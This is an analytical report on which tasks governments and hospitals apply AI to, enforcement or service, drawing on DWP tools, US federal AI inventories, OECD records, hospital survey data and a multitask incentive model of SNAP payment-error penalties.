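# How Institutions Choose What AI Is Used For, and Who Benefits

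## How an institution decides where to use AI

Governments, hospitals, insurers and companies have chosen to use artificial intelligence (AI) for thousands of jobs, from sorting post to reading medical scans. A deployment target is the task an institution applies AI to, together with the people the task affects. For example, "scoring requests for benefit advances for signs of fraud before paying them" is specific enough that one can ask who gains and who might lose, whereas "AI in welfare" is too vague to be a deployment target.

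An institution can often use the same AI model in ways that benefit different people. For example, a benefits agency with a model that extracts facts from letters, payslips and tenancy agreements could run it on current claimants' files to look for grounds to end their benefits. It could also run the model on records held by other public bodies to look for people who qualify for help but never applied.

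A working system shows how small the technical difference can be. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits and pensions to more than 23 million people. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record of one of its tools, the department runs about 25,000 incoming letters a day through BART, a language model from Facebook's AI group. Staff give the model a set of labels, such as financial hardship or suicide. The software turns each label into a statement, and the model estimates how likely it is that the letter implies the statement. Letters that score high go onto a daily list, and trained staff decide whether the writer needs urgent help. With labels like "undeclared partner" or "unreported work", the same method could produce a list for fraud investigators. DWP does not do this, and it keeps the tool out of decisions about entitlement.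 (The tool also cannot find people who never applied, since it works only on letters from people who wrote in.)

### Enforcement uses and service uses

Enforcement uses of AI find, check, flag or sanction people or claims, while service uses help people get something they want or are entitled to. DWP's letter scanner is a service use. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* record describes an enforcement use. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people, and new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and the riskiest requests go to a member of staff before DWP pays any money.

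This report uses several terms from benefits and health insurance. Program integrity is the work of preventing and recovering wrong or fraudulent payments from a public programme. Auditors track it with a payment error rate, the share of benefit money paid in wrong amounts or to ineligible people. Take-up is the share of people eligible for a benefit who receive it. Prior authorization is a rule that an insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment it did not approve in advance.

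In prior authorization, an insurer can use a model to pick out requests to refuse, and a clinic can use one to fill in the forms so that the patient gets treated sooner. A check that stops an overpayment is enforcement, but it can also spare an honest claimant a debt, because DWP tries to recover most of what it overpays. So "enforcement" and "service" describe what a tool does to the people it is used on, not whether the use is good.

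### From a budget to a working system

Most public AI systems go through some version of six steps: a budget or mandate, a problem statement, a business case, procurement, a pilot and full use. The order can vary, and institutions skip steps for cheap tools. In a company or a private hospital, the board and the finance chief do what the legislature and the budget office do in government. The American rules are the easiest to follow because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them out in 2025. DWP's fraud model is a good example to consider alongside them.

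A legislature first votes money or orders an agency to act, and a treasury or budget office then allocates the money. At this stage they look for a reason to spend, such as a new law, a scandal, an audit finding or a forecast. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* traces DWP's model to an audit finding in a 2020 report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Auditors estimated suspected fraud in online advances at about 100,000 claims over 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. DWP responded with a set of controls that included the model.

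The government has awarded DWP £6.7 billion over nine years for work on fraud and error, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). It did so on the understanding that the work would reduce benefit spending, and the official forecasts already include the savings. A DWP team that wanted to raise benefit take-up would have had to look for money elsewhere.

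American agencies face a different constraint, because they have to budget so early. Their budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year does, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out, so officials have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. The Technology Modernization Fund, a central pot of money, is more flexible, but agencies are generally expected to repay its awards out of savings or later appropriations. If a project helps people but saves no money, the agency has to find the repayment in a future budget.

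Next, someone, usually a programme manager or data scientist, has to turn the purpose into a problem that a model can work on. This choice gets less attention than it deserves. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They found that people negotiated the problem as they went along and rarely considered ethics explicitly. In their hiring example, an employer wants "good" salespeople, but nobody can measure "good", so the project becomes predicting sales figures. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly argues that putting a goal into numbers can prioritise some aims over others.

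DWP in effect asked which requests would turn out to be fraudulent, and the model learned from the outcomes of past requests. Data on the same claimants might also help predict which of them will run out of food money before their first payment. Outside reviewers rarely question the choice of what to predict. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells American agencies how to fill in their AI use case inventory, a published list of the AI applications that a public body reports using or testing. Agencies must state what problem the AI should solve and what benefits they expect for their mission "and/or the general public", so they can complete the form without naming any benefit to the public.

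The office that wants the system writes the business case, which argues that the project is worth its cost, and senior officials or the budget office approve it. American rules are strictest for high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that affect rights or safety. These uses include deciding who gets a benefit and detecting benefit fraud. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires an agency to write an impact assessment before it deploys such a system. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the existing process, using metrics or qualitative analysis, and cover data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and any expected savings. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer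 oversees this process and can waive individual requirements in writing.

Savings usually dominate a form like that in counter-fraud work because funders asked for them, though they need not. In 2023 the chief operating officer of the British civil service told departments to expect £3 back for every £1 they spend on countering fraud. DWP did not have to comply because it had promised a public target for reducing fraud and error instead, but it told the National Audit Office that it expects to do better than three to one. Its main measure of success adds the past overpayments that staff find, discounted for money DWP will never recover, to an estimate of the future overpayments they prevented. The estimate depends on how long each wrong payment would otherwise have continued, which nobody can observe. DWP revised its assumptions in 2023-24, which made each overpayment it detected from the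 following year count for more.

Then the institution buys the system or builds it. DWP built its fraud model itself and held a competition to hire a consultancy, Accenture, to help build the letter scanner. Buying is common, and contractors were involved in most of the deployed American federal systems whose origin is on record. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) calls for buyers, lawyers and technical staff to define the requirements together, watch demonstrations in realistic conditions, test the competing products, and write monitoring into the contract. OMB also encourages agencies to pay for performance, but warns them to check that the metrics track the mission. Under savings-based payment, some contracts pay a vendor a share of the spending that its work prevents.

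Practice is looser, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven American cities who deal with buying technology. In a full competition, officials scored written bids and invited the best bidders to give a live demonstration. But in many cities a department could buy anything below a set price on a purchasing card, so free and cheap AI tools often came in without a competition or a negotiated contract. When purchases were reviewed, cost weighed heavily. Officials also learned much of what AI is for from salespeople's demonstrations, so a vendor can influence what a city uses AI for before the city has written down a problem.

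The vendor often relies on a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The developer decides what its models are good at, and it can forbid some uses through a usage restriction, a term in its contract or policy. Buyers mostly take these decisions as given.

A pilot is a limited trial. In the United States, an agency's chief AI officer must certify that a high-impact pilot may go ahead. The pilot is then exempt from the usual minimum safeguards, though OMB wants agencies to apply them where practicable and to let people opt out when possible. A pilot is supposed to produce evidence of whether the system works. For the advances model, DWP compares requests the model flags with a random control group, and reports that the model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk. For the letter scanner, DWP used at least 15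 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. Staff then checked the output by hand every day in a controlled live setting. The test set was small, and the department probably learned more from the daily checks. Pilots can also last a long time. In October 2025 DWP had one fraud model in live use and four in development, three of them since 2022-23.

Full use begins when an accountable official accepts the remaining risk and the system becomes part of ordinary work. If the use is high-impact, American agencies must monitor the system's performance, train its operators, and offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Officials should decide in advance what would make them retire a system.

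At this point, someone should check whether the predictions in the business case came true, but often nobody can. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that most governments lack the means to measure the overall results of their AI use, including service quality and harm as well as money. DWP's fraud model saved an estimated £4.4 million over three years. However, the National Audit Office found that the department could not say what the model had cost, because it could not separate that from its other spending on data analytics.

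### Two ways to be wrong

Any institution that decides who gets money or treatment can make two kinds of error. It can pay someone who is not entitled to the money, or pay someone too much. It can also refuse or end a benefit or service for someone entitled to it, which is a wrongful denial. People who qualify but never apply are a related problem, which shows up only as low take-up because no official has refused them anything.

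Whoever sets the score above which a fraud model flags a request is explicitly trading missed fraud against delays for honest people. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for an advance, and 40 of the requests are fraudulent. With a high threshold, the model flags 50 requests, 20 of them fraudulent. With a low threshold, it flags 200, 35 of them fraudulent. The lower threshold catches 15 more frauds and delays 135 more honest people. How much harm that does depends on what happens after the flag. At DWP, a member of staff makes the decision without knowing that a model flagged the case. For high-risk requests that staff approve, the median delay is one day longer than for automatic approvals. The same threshold would do far more damage in a system where a flag stops the money for months.

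| Error | Who notices it | Who pays for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying wrongly | Auditors who check samples of payments, and fraud investigators | Taxpayers or people who pay insurance premiums, and sometimes the recipient, who may have to pay the money back |
| Denying wrongly | The person refused, if they know the rules; the institution, if that person complains or appeals | The person refused, and whoever steps in to help them, such as family or a charity |

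The difference between the two rows matters for AI. An audit sample of payments leaves out everyone the agency turned away, and a wrongful denial that nobody appeals looks like a saving in the accounts.

### Four explanations

If institutions do lean toward enforcement and cost control when they choose where to use AI, four explanations could account for it. The explanations can overlap, so each is useful mainly for predicting where institutions will use AI next.

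- Institutions pursue what others measure them on, and so they aim AI at a measured proxy, a number that stands in for a goal and earns the reward in its place. AI should then go next to tasks that move an audited figure such as the payment error rate, and it should change direction when somebody changes the figure.
- Institutions serve those in power, and the people who control budgets and contracts steer AI toward uses that suit them. AI should then bear down mostly on people with little political or market weight, and better metrics alone should not alter that.
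- Enforcement and cost control are good uses of AI, because they protect the money that services depend on. AI should then go wherever the losses are largest, including to the tax affairs of the rich, and these uses should still look worthwhile after a fair count of both kinds of error.
- The pattern is an early stage, in which institutions begin with the tasks that are easiest to automate. Service uses should then catch up as AI gets cheaper and better, even if nobody changes the rules or the incentives.

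## What governments and hospitals report using AI for

Published records show that police and border agencies use AI mostly for enforcement, but most governments that keep records list more AI for office work, research or services than for enforcement. This is narrower than critics' frequent claim that surveillance and enforcement get the technology first while services wait. The four explanations are needed only if the critics' claim is roughly true.

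### The American inventory

The United States keeps the most detailed record of its government's AI use. OMB combines the federal agencies' AI use case inventories into one public file, and the 2025 file has 3,611 entries. Agencies choose a topic for each entry, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, counts the entries under each topic.

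| Topic | Entries in 2025 | Share of all entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 758 | 21% |
| Administrative functions | 424 | 12% |
| IT | 394 | 11% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 8% |
| Health and medical | 272 | 8% |
| Service delivery | 150 | 4% |
| Benefits processing | 56 | 2% |
| All other topics, and entries with no topic | 1,272 | 35% |

Law enforcement has 285 entries, while service delivery and benefits processing have 206 combined, so the critics are right if services are defined that narrowly. But health care is also a service to the people who receive it, and including it brings the services total to 478. I would not rely heavily on either comparison, because agencies gave no topic for a significant portion of entries, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* points out.

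A tool's topic describes its field of work and can reveal little about how the tool affects people. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has a model that finds disability claims very likely to succeed so that staff can approve them quickly. Two other models flag claims that probably contain errors for closer review. The Department of Health and Human Services has two tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Those tools check and flag people's work, but a count of law enforcement entries could easily miss them.

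Agencies mostly use AI for the work they already do, so the mix of uses depends heavily on the agency. According to Brookings, 36% of the Department of Homeland Security's entries support law enforcement (86 of 238), as do 54% of the Justice Department's (170 of 314). Together, the two departments account for 256 of the government's 285 law enforcement entries. At the Social Security Administration, 52% of entries (only 17) support services and benefits. Health and medical uses make up 45% of entries from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans.

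Within Homeland Security, Customs and Border Protection lists 49 law enforcement uses and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) lists 29, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). ICE's total number of uses nearly doubled in a year. Law enforcement's share of the department's uses did not rise, though. In 2024 the department put 70 of its 183 entries (38%) in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* under "law and justice". The categories changed between the two years, so the comparison is rough.

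The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026) carries a Washington Post analysis of federal agencies' disclosures about AI. It reports that ICE officers scan people's faces in the field with an app called Mobile Fortify. A system from the data company Palantir also helps ICE's deportation division by extracting addresses from handwritten records such as warrants. ICE says that officers review the data themselves and that the system is not a primary basis for enforcement.

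Law enforcement uses appear to have reached full operation first at the Justice Department. Weslan Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, found that they make up about 62% of the department's deployed uses, while most of its pilots and unfinished projects are for administration and IT. A service use at the VA, a tool that recommends benefits to veterans, was further behind. The VA listed the tool but told the Washington Post that it had not yet tested or deployed it. Two departments are too few to establish a general order. The 2025 form has a field for the date when a use became operational, so a researcher could test the order across the whole government, wherever agencies filled the field in.

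### Why the American totals conflict

Science tops the table because NASA went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from a change in reporting, with no major change in use. NASA had begun to include research and development projects that it used to leave out.

The largest category in 2024 was "mission-enabling", which covered finance, human resources, buildings, cybersecurity, IT, procurement and other administration. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that it made up about 46% of uses. Health and medical uses followed with 13%, and government services or benefits with 9%. The 2025 file has no "mission-enabling" category. Its closest equivalents are four separate topics (administrative functions, IT, procurement and finance, and cybersecurity), which together hold 961 entries,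 or 27%. The lower share does not necessarily mean that agencies turned away from office uses, because NASA's entries enlarged the 2025 total, many entries have no topic, and OMB moved common office software into a separate file.

News reports also differ on growth. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses to 3,611, while Brookings gives 69%, because they start from different counts for 2024. Martorana's announcement on 15 January 2025 put the total at more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies, and 1,757 almost certainly comes from that early tally. By 23 January, further submissions had brought OMB's total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The 69% figure is better because it uses the fuller count, but it still reflects NASA's change in reporting. Without NASA, entries grew by 51%.

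Government Executive counts 56 agencies that submitted inventories for 2025, while Brookings counts 41. No published source explains the gap, but the likely reason is an OMB rule about ordinary software. It lets agencies report twenty common uses, such as summarising a long report or transcribing a meeting, on a single combined form. Some small agencies have nothing else to report. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, lists only commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An agency like this has submitted an inventory but has no entry of its own in the main file.

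The headline total also includes systems that are not in operation. AI Analytics finds 1,040 entries marked as deployed, 440 pilots, 1,479 projects still being developed or purchased, and 314 that agencies have retired. The rest have no clear stage listed.

### What agencies expect to gain

Agencies most often justify AI by the staff time or money it should save. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) searched 2,821 answers about expected benefits for keywords. Words about efficiency appeared in 45% of the answers, accuracy or consistency in 15%, safety or security in 6.1%, and access to services in 5.7%. Only 13 answers mentioned equity or fairness. A keyword search is crude, and faster work can help the public even when the answer does not mention that benefit. Entries that mentioned the public usually presented efficiency as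 a way to provide quicker services or better security.

According to AI Analytics, 130 of the 445 entries that agencies label high-impact are in law enforcement. That is 29% of high-impact entries, while law enforcement makes up 8% of all entries. The VA has the most high-impact entries of any agency, at 215, and many of those concern patient care.

The figure of 130 is probably too low, because agencies decide which of their own uses deserve the label. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and found that 44 of them had lost the top classification by 2025. The Justice Department placed 32 entries in a new category for uses that seem high-impact but, in the agency's judgement, are not, and it gave the same one-sentence reason for all of them. Brookings counts nine Justice law enforcement uses among the downgrades, including tools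 that triage threats for the FBI. (Agencies also left much of the required risk information blank.)

### Records from other countries

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, studied 200 government uses of AI across 11 functions, from tax to justice. Among these uses, services to the public are the most common activity, closely followed by internal operations, and oversight and policymaking are rarer. About six in ten uses aim to automate, streamline or personalise a process or service. About a third could improve accountability or spot anomalies, a category that would include much enforcement. Few create opportunities for people outside government, such as citizens, charities or businesses, which the OECD considers a gap.

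The 200 cases are not a representative sample, and the OECD says its findings do not generalise. Its staff gathered the cases from desk research, meetings with officials and existing collections of cases. Officials have more reason to tell an international body about a helpful chatbot than about a fraud-scoring system. Delegates also suggested that governments no longer think to report older systems as AI, which may be why few of the cases come from tax administration.

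The OECD compared its cases with two larger databases. The European Commission's listed nearly 1,500 uses in March 2025, and public services and engagement was the largest category. A Latin American and Caribbean database listed about 700 systems, with enforcement the largest category and public services second. That ranking is the strongest international evidence for the critics' claim, but the database defines enforcement broadly. It includes predicting who will break rules and recognising faces or objects, as well as registering documents and supporting inspections. The OECD would classify most of these as internal operations or oversight, so enforcement ranks first partly because of how the database labels systems.

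Databases that cover the same country can list different systems. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that sources for the same jurisdiction overlapped only selectively.

Australia asks each agency for a public statement instead of a list of systems. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of the agencies that have to publish one. In November 2025 they found 101 statements and 72 agencies without one. Agencies most often reported using AI for workplace productivity, which for many meant Microsoft's Copilot.

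Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. Such a statement can leave out automated systems, because Australian agencies generally do not count fixed rules as AI. The tax office, for example, excludes analytics that apply rules without inferring anything from the data. An agency could stop someone's payments with an automated rule and not mention it in its AI statement. Pan and colleagues add that a rule a model has learned from data also falls outside the reporting requirement once an agency freezes it in place.

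The evidence on American states is thinner. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) sorts federal, state and city cases into "AI for support" and "AI for control". Because the cases were selected, they cannot show how common either type is. The labels also do not match the critics' concern. For instance, the paper classes the Postal Service's automated mail sorting as control and NASA's Mars rover as support.

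### Hospitals

American hospitals answer a regular survey about their technology, so information about their AI use depends less on what each hospital decides to publish. The survey goes to every hospital's chief executive, and the person who knows most about the hospital's IT is supposed to fill it in. The 2024 survey ran from April to September, and 2,253 acute care hospitals outside the federal system responded, or 51% of them. The analysts weighted the answers to correct for lower response rates among some kinds of hospital.

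The questions cover predictive AI, meaning models in or launched from the electronic health record that classify patients or events or give them a risk score. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier. The table shows what those hospitals used it for.

| Use, among hospitals with any predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the health risks of inpatients | 92% | 92% |
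| Finding high-risk outpatients who need follow-up | 78% | 87% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 36% | 61% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% |
| Monitoring health | 34% | 33% |

Hospitals were using AI in patient care before its use in billing took off, the opposite of the order critics describe. Billing use grew fastest, partly because inpatient risk prediction had almost no room left to grow and partly because a hospital chain can bring a tool into many hospitals with one decision. Billing software mainly helps hospitals get paid with less work and is not enforcement against patients. Whether patients gain depends on what hospitals do with the savings.

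Access to AI varies more by hospital than by use. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The rate was 96% at the largest hospitals and 59% at the smallest, and 81% at urban hospitals and 56% at rural ones. Patients at small independent hospitals are therefore much less likely to have a model monitoring them for signs of decline.

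The survey's figures are probably too low in every row, because the analysts counted a blank answer about a particular use as a "no". Hospitals reported only whether they used AI for each purpose, so a model on one ward counts the same as one that scores every patient. The fieldwork ended in September 2024, before much of the recent spread of more capable AI.

### Counting uses, money or people

All of these records count uses, and counting money or people can give a different answer. Suppose a benefits agency has ten AI tools. Six are office tools for summarising and drafting. Three are service tools that help people fill in forms, translate letters and find urgent cases. Only one is a fraud model, but it scores every claim.

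| | Tools | Yearly cost | People whose cases the AI handles | People who get help, or face a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 6 | $2 million | 0 | 0 |
| Services | 3 | $3 million | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Enforcement | 1 | $5 million | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |

Most of this agency's AI tools are for office work, but half of its AI budget goes to enforcement, which also accounts for more than 90% of the people whose cases the AI handles. The fraud model flags only 100,000 of the five million people it checks, however, so services affect four times as many people in a way they would notice. This comparison still leaves out how much each person gains or loses. A translated letter may save someone an hour, while a mistaken fraud flag could leave someone else without money for weeks.

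No one can make these calculations from the American government's inventory, because OMB's 2025 form has no field for what a use costs or how many people it affects. The 2024 form had a field for contract numbers, which could be used to look up spending, but in 2025 OMB replaced it with one for the vendor's name. The Washington Post's analysts also could not tell from the disclosures how much anyone uses the tools.

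The entries also differ in scope. The VA lists particular models of ultrasound machine as separate entries, and some agencies list statistical programming languages. Government scientists have eight entries about whales and dolphins, while the app that ICE officers use to scan faces has one, so a simple count gives the whale and dolphin work eight times the weight.

### What is missing from the records

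The American inventory is the most complete of these records, and it still has large gaps.

- Agencies can keep a use out of the public file, or remove details, where the law allows it. The Justice Department says it withheld some information, and it describes the output of one FBI tool only as "text". AI Analytics counts 24 entries marked as withheld, but 15 are NASA's and none are from Justice or Homeland Security. The gaps in police work are therefore in the vague entries, and in any uses that agencies removed entirely.
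- Some agencies simply fail to report. Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had at first left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW.
- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory, and other agencies leave out national security systems. The Pentagon has told vendors that it wants AI agents with "decision-making capabilities" for its Special Operations forces.
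- The inventory does not cover AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed, as Brookings notes. The Trump administration set up that body in 2025 to find waste, fraud and abuse, so its AI would probably add to the enforcement and cost-control side.
- Ordinary chatbots and office assistants barely appear. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the separate commercial file named Copilot, but the file does not show what staff do with it or what data they give it.

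The first four gaps mostly hide enforcement, security and cost control, and the last hides office work. Agencies have less reason to hide a service that people like, so the published counts probably overstate the share of AI uses that are services.

### How far the claim holds

In the American comparison, law enforcement would need 193 more entries to match services and health combined, about three times the number that inspectors found missing at Homeland Security. Hidden entries could make up that difference, but this is unlikely because the largest exclusions are military and intelligence systems, many of which are not used to check or sanction members of the public.

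"Enforcement before services" is therefore wrong as a general account of what governments use AI for, and it does not fit hospitals either. It is right about police and border agencies, and it fits high-impact uses better than uses overall, because law enforcement's share of high-impact uses is several times its share of all entries. Whether enforcement usually comes first in time remains open, because only the Justice Department's figures provide direct evidence. The patterns that need explaining are that enforcement agencies have so many high-impact uses and that agencies in every field so often justify AI by the time and money it will save them.

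## The view that institutions choose what they are measured on

If institutions use AI to improve whatever others measure them on, they may use it for enforcement without particularly favouring enforcement. In benefits work, the measure that brings an agency money or keeps it out of trouble is usually a count of wrong payments. The best test so far is the American food aid programme, where Congress has made one kind of error very expensive.

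### Two tasks, one of them measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some of them. A benefits office, for instance, has to pay people the right amounts and help those who qualify to get and keep their benefits. Suppose auditors measure accuracy and nobody measures help. The office puts effort *a* into accuracy and effort *h* into help.

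The employer pays a fixed sum *F* plus a bonus *p* for each unit of measured accuracy:

pay = F + p × (a + luck)

Luck comes in because measurement is imperfect, and an auditor may happen to pick a bad batch of cases. Effort also has a cost to the office. Holmström and Milgrom allow for many cost functions, and a simple invented one is enough to show how the model works:

cost = ½a² + ½h² + ½ah − 12(a + h)

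The squared terms make each task harder the more of it the office does. The term ½ah makes each task harder when the office does more of the other, because both need the same staff. The last term is there because benefits office staff usually want to do some of both tasks even without a bonus.

The office chooses *a* and *h* to make pay minus cost as large as possible. It adds accuracy work until the next unit costs as much as the bonus, so a + ½h − 12 = p. It adds help until the next unit costs more than the satisfaction staff get from it, so h + ½a − 12 = 0. Solving the two equations gives a = 8 + 4p/3 and h = 8 − 2p/3.

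| Bonus (p) | Effort on accuracy (a) | Effort on help (h) | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

A bigger bonus makes the office work harder in total and improves accuracy a lot. But the extra accuracy work makes each hour of help harder for the staff, so they give less help, and at a bonus of 12 they stop giving any. Anyone who looks only at the audit will think the bonus is a success.

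This result depends on the ½ah term. If accuracy work made it easier to help people, the term would be negative and a bigger bonus would raise both accuracy and help. A new computer system might have this effect, since clean records let staff pay the right amount and approve people sooner. Much of the argument about penalties for payment errors is about whether accuracy and access compete for the same staff and money.

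The model also gives the best size for the bonus. If a unit of accuracy is worth V to the public and a unit of help is worth W, the best bonus in this example is

p = (V − ½W) ÷ (1 + ¾rσ²)

where r is how much the office dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. With no luck and two equally valuable tasks, the bonus should be half of what it would be if help did not matter. If help is worth twice as much as accuracy, the best bonus is zero. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why so many employers pay flat salaries, and why paying teachers for their pupils' test scores can backfire.

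AI can enter the model as extra work that costs the staff no effort. A tool that adds a unit of accuracy earns the office p. A tool that adds a unit of help earns nothing, so the office will buy it only if the people in charge care enough about help to pay for it themselves. (AI developers have a version of the same problem, because tasks that a computer can grade are easier to train models on.)

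### Agencies that cannot see their results

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do ("outputs") and whether they can observe what difference the work makes ("outcomes").

| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers cannot observe outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Managers can observe outputs** | Production agencies, such as a tax office | Procedural agencies, such as an army in peacetime |
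| **Managers cannot observe outputs** | Craft agencies, such as an army at war | Coping agencies, such as schools and police patrols |

Managers who cannot observe outcomes have to manage by what they can observe. Almost any agency can estimate how many minutes a drafting tool saves, but few can tell whether a veteran's health improved because a chatbot explained the rules. This would explain why American agencies justify AI by efficiency far more often than by access to services. It also fits the rapid growth of AI in hospital billing, since hospitals can see whether each bill is paid or refused. Police can count the people they identify or arrest much more easily than the crimes they prevent, so one would expect them to want AI that finds people.

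A benefits agency fits more than one of Wilson's categories. It is a production agency when it pays people, because an auditor can check whether a payment was correct. But the agency may have no record to examine for eligible people who gave up on the form.

### The price of a payment error

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, gave 42.4 million Americans $95.8 billion to buy food in the 2025 fiscal year. States run the programme, and the federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves. From October 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 requires each state to pay a share of its residents' benefits, and the share depends on the state's payment error rate. The table applies the new scale to the 2025 error rates, using counts for the 50 states from *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh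 and Rosenbaum, 2026).

| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in this band in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% or more | 15% | 19, of which 6 can delay paying |

The six states that can delay, along with the District of Columbia, have rates of at least 13.33%. The Senate added that exception late, reportedly to win over Alaska's senators. A state's share usually depends on its rate three years earlier, but for the first year the state can choose between its 2025 and 2026 rates.

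Bergh and Rosenbaum work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the cost share. They estimate that the cost share would move roughly $9 billion a year from the federal budget to the states. It rises in steps, so a small change in accuracy can make a large difference to what a state owes. Colorado's error rate was 10.09%, which would cost it about $210 million a year. Removing roughly $1.4 million of errors could bring the rate just below 10% and save the state about $70 million.

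Chance could easily produce a change of that size, because auditors check only a sample of cases. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' shares of the cost will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone. In the two-task model, that much random variation is a reason to make the bonus weaker.

The formula itself is simple:

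payment error rate = total counted errors ÷ total benefits paid

A household's counted error is the difference between what it received and what it should have received. If a household should get $300 a month, paying it either $400 or $200 counts as a $100 error. If the household is eligible, auditors ignore any difference of $58 or less a month, the tolerance for fiscal 2026. If it is not eligible, the whole payment counts as an error.

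Both totals cover only households that receive benefits, so wrongly refusing a family does not add to a state's counted errors. A separate federal measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, covers wrongful denials and terminations. A state can lose hundreds of millions of dollars for paying households the wrong amount, but Bergh and Rosenbaum report that the Case and Procedural Error Rate carries "no commensurate penalties". Congress used to pay bonuses to states that did well on it, but ended them in the 2018 farm bill.

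### Which households lower the rate

Kevin Corinth, an economist at the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, points out in *Paying for Payment Errors* (2026) that a state cannot always lower its error rate by refusing people, because a refusal also removes a benefit from the denominator. Suppose a state has counted errors of E on total benefits of T, and it enrols a household with benefit B and expected counted error e. The rate goes from E/T to (E + e)/(T + B), so enrolling the household lowers the rate exactly when its expected counted error as a share of its benefit, e/B, is below the state's current rate, E/T.

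Suppose a state pays out $100,000 with $10,000 of counted errors, a rate of 10%. Enrolling a household with a $400 benefit and a $20 expected error, a ratio of 5%, lowers the state's rate to 9.98%. Enrolling a household with a $150 benefit and a $60 expected error, a ratio of 40%, instead raises the rate from 10% to 10.04%. The table adds a household in between and compares this state with one that has a 6% rate. The households are invented.

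| Household | Monthly benefit | Expected counted error | Ratio | Effect of enrolling at a 10% rate | Effect of enrolling at a 6% rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family with a steady wage | $400 | $20 | 5% | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Parent whose shifts change | $300 | $27 | 9% | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Student who shares a flat | $150 | $60 | 40% | Raises it | Raises it |

As a state makes fewer errors, more households become a liability, because enrolling them would raise its error rate. Enrolling a parent with changing shifts can lower the error rate of a state that makes many errors but raise that of a state that makes few.

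A household with a high ratio may still be eligible. The student's $60 could come from a 40% chance that an auditor would find no entitlement and count the full $150. Out of 100 students like this, 60 would qualify. A state that refused all 100 would improve its rate but wrongly deny those 60.

A tool that predicts payment errors computes this ranking. An agency can train a model on past audited cases to estimate the counted error for each household. The agency already knows each household's benefit, so it can then compute the ratio and sort the households by it, with the riskiest first. Some tools may predict the chance of an error instead of its size in dollars, which would give a similar list with some households in a different order.

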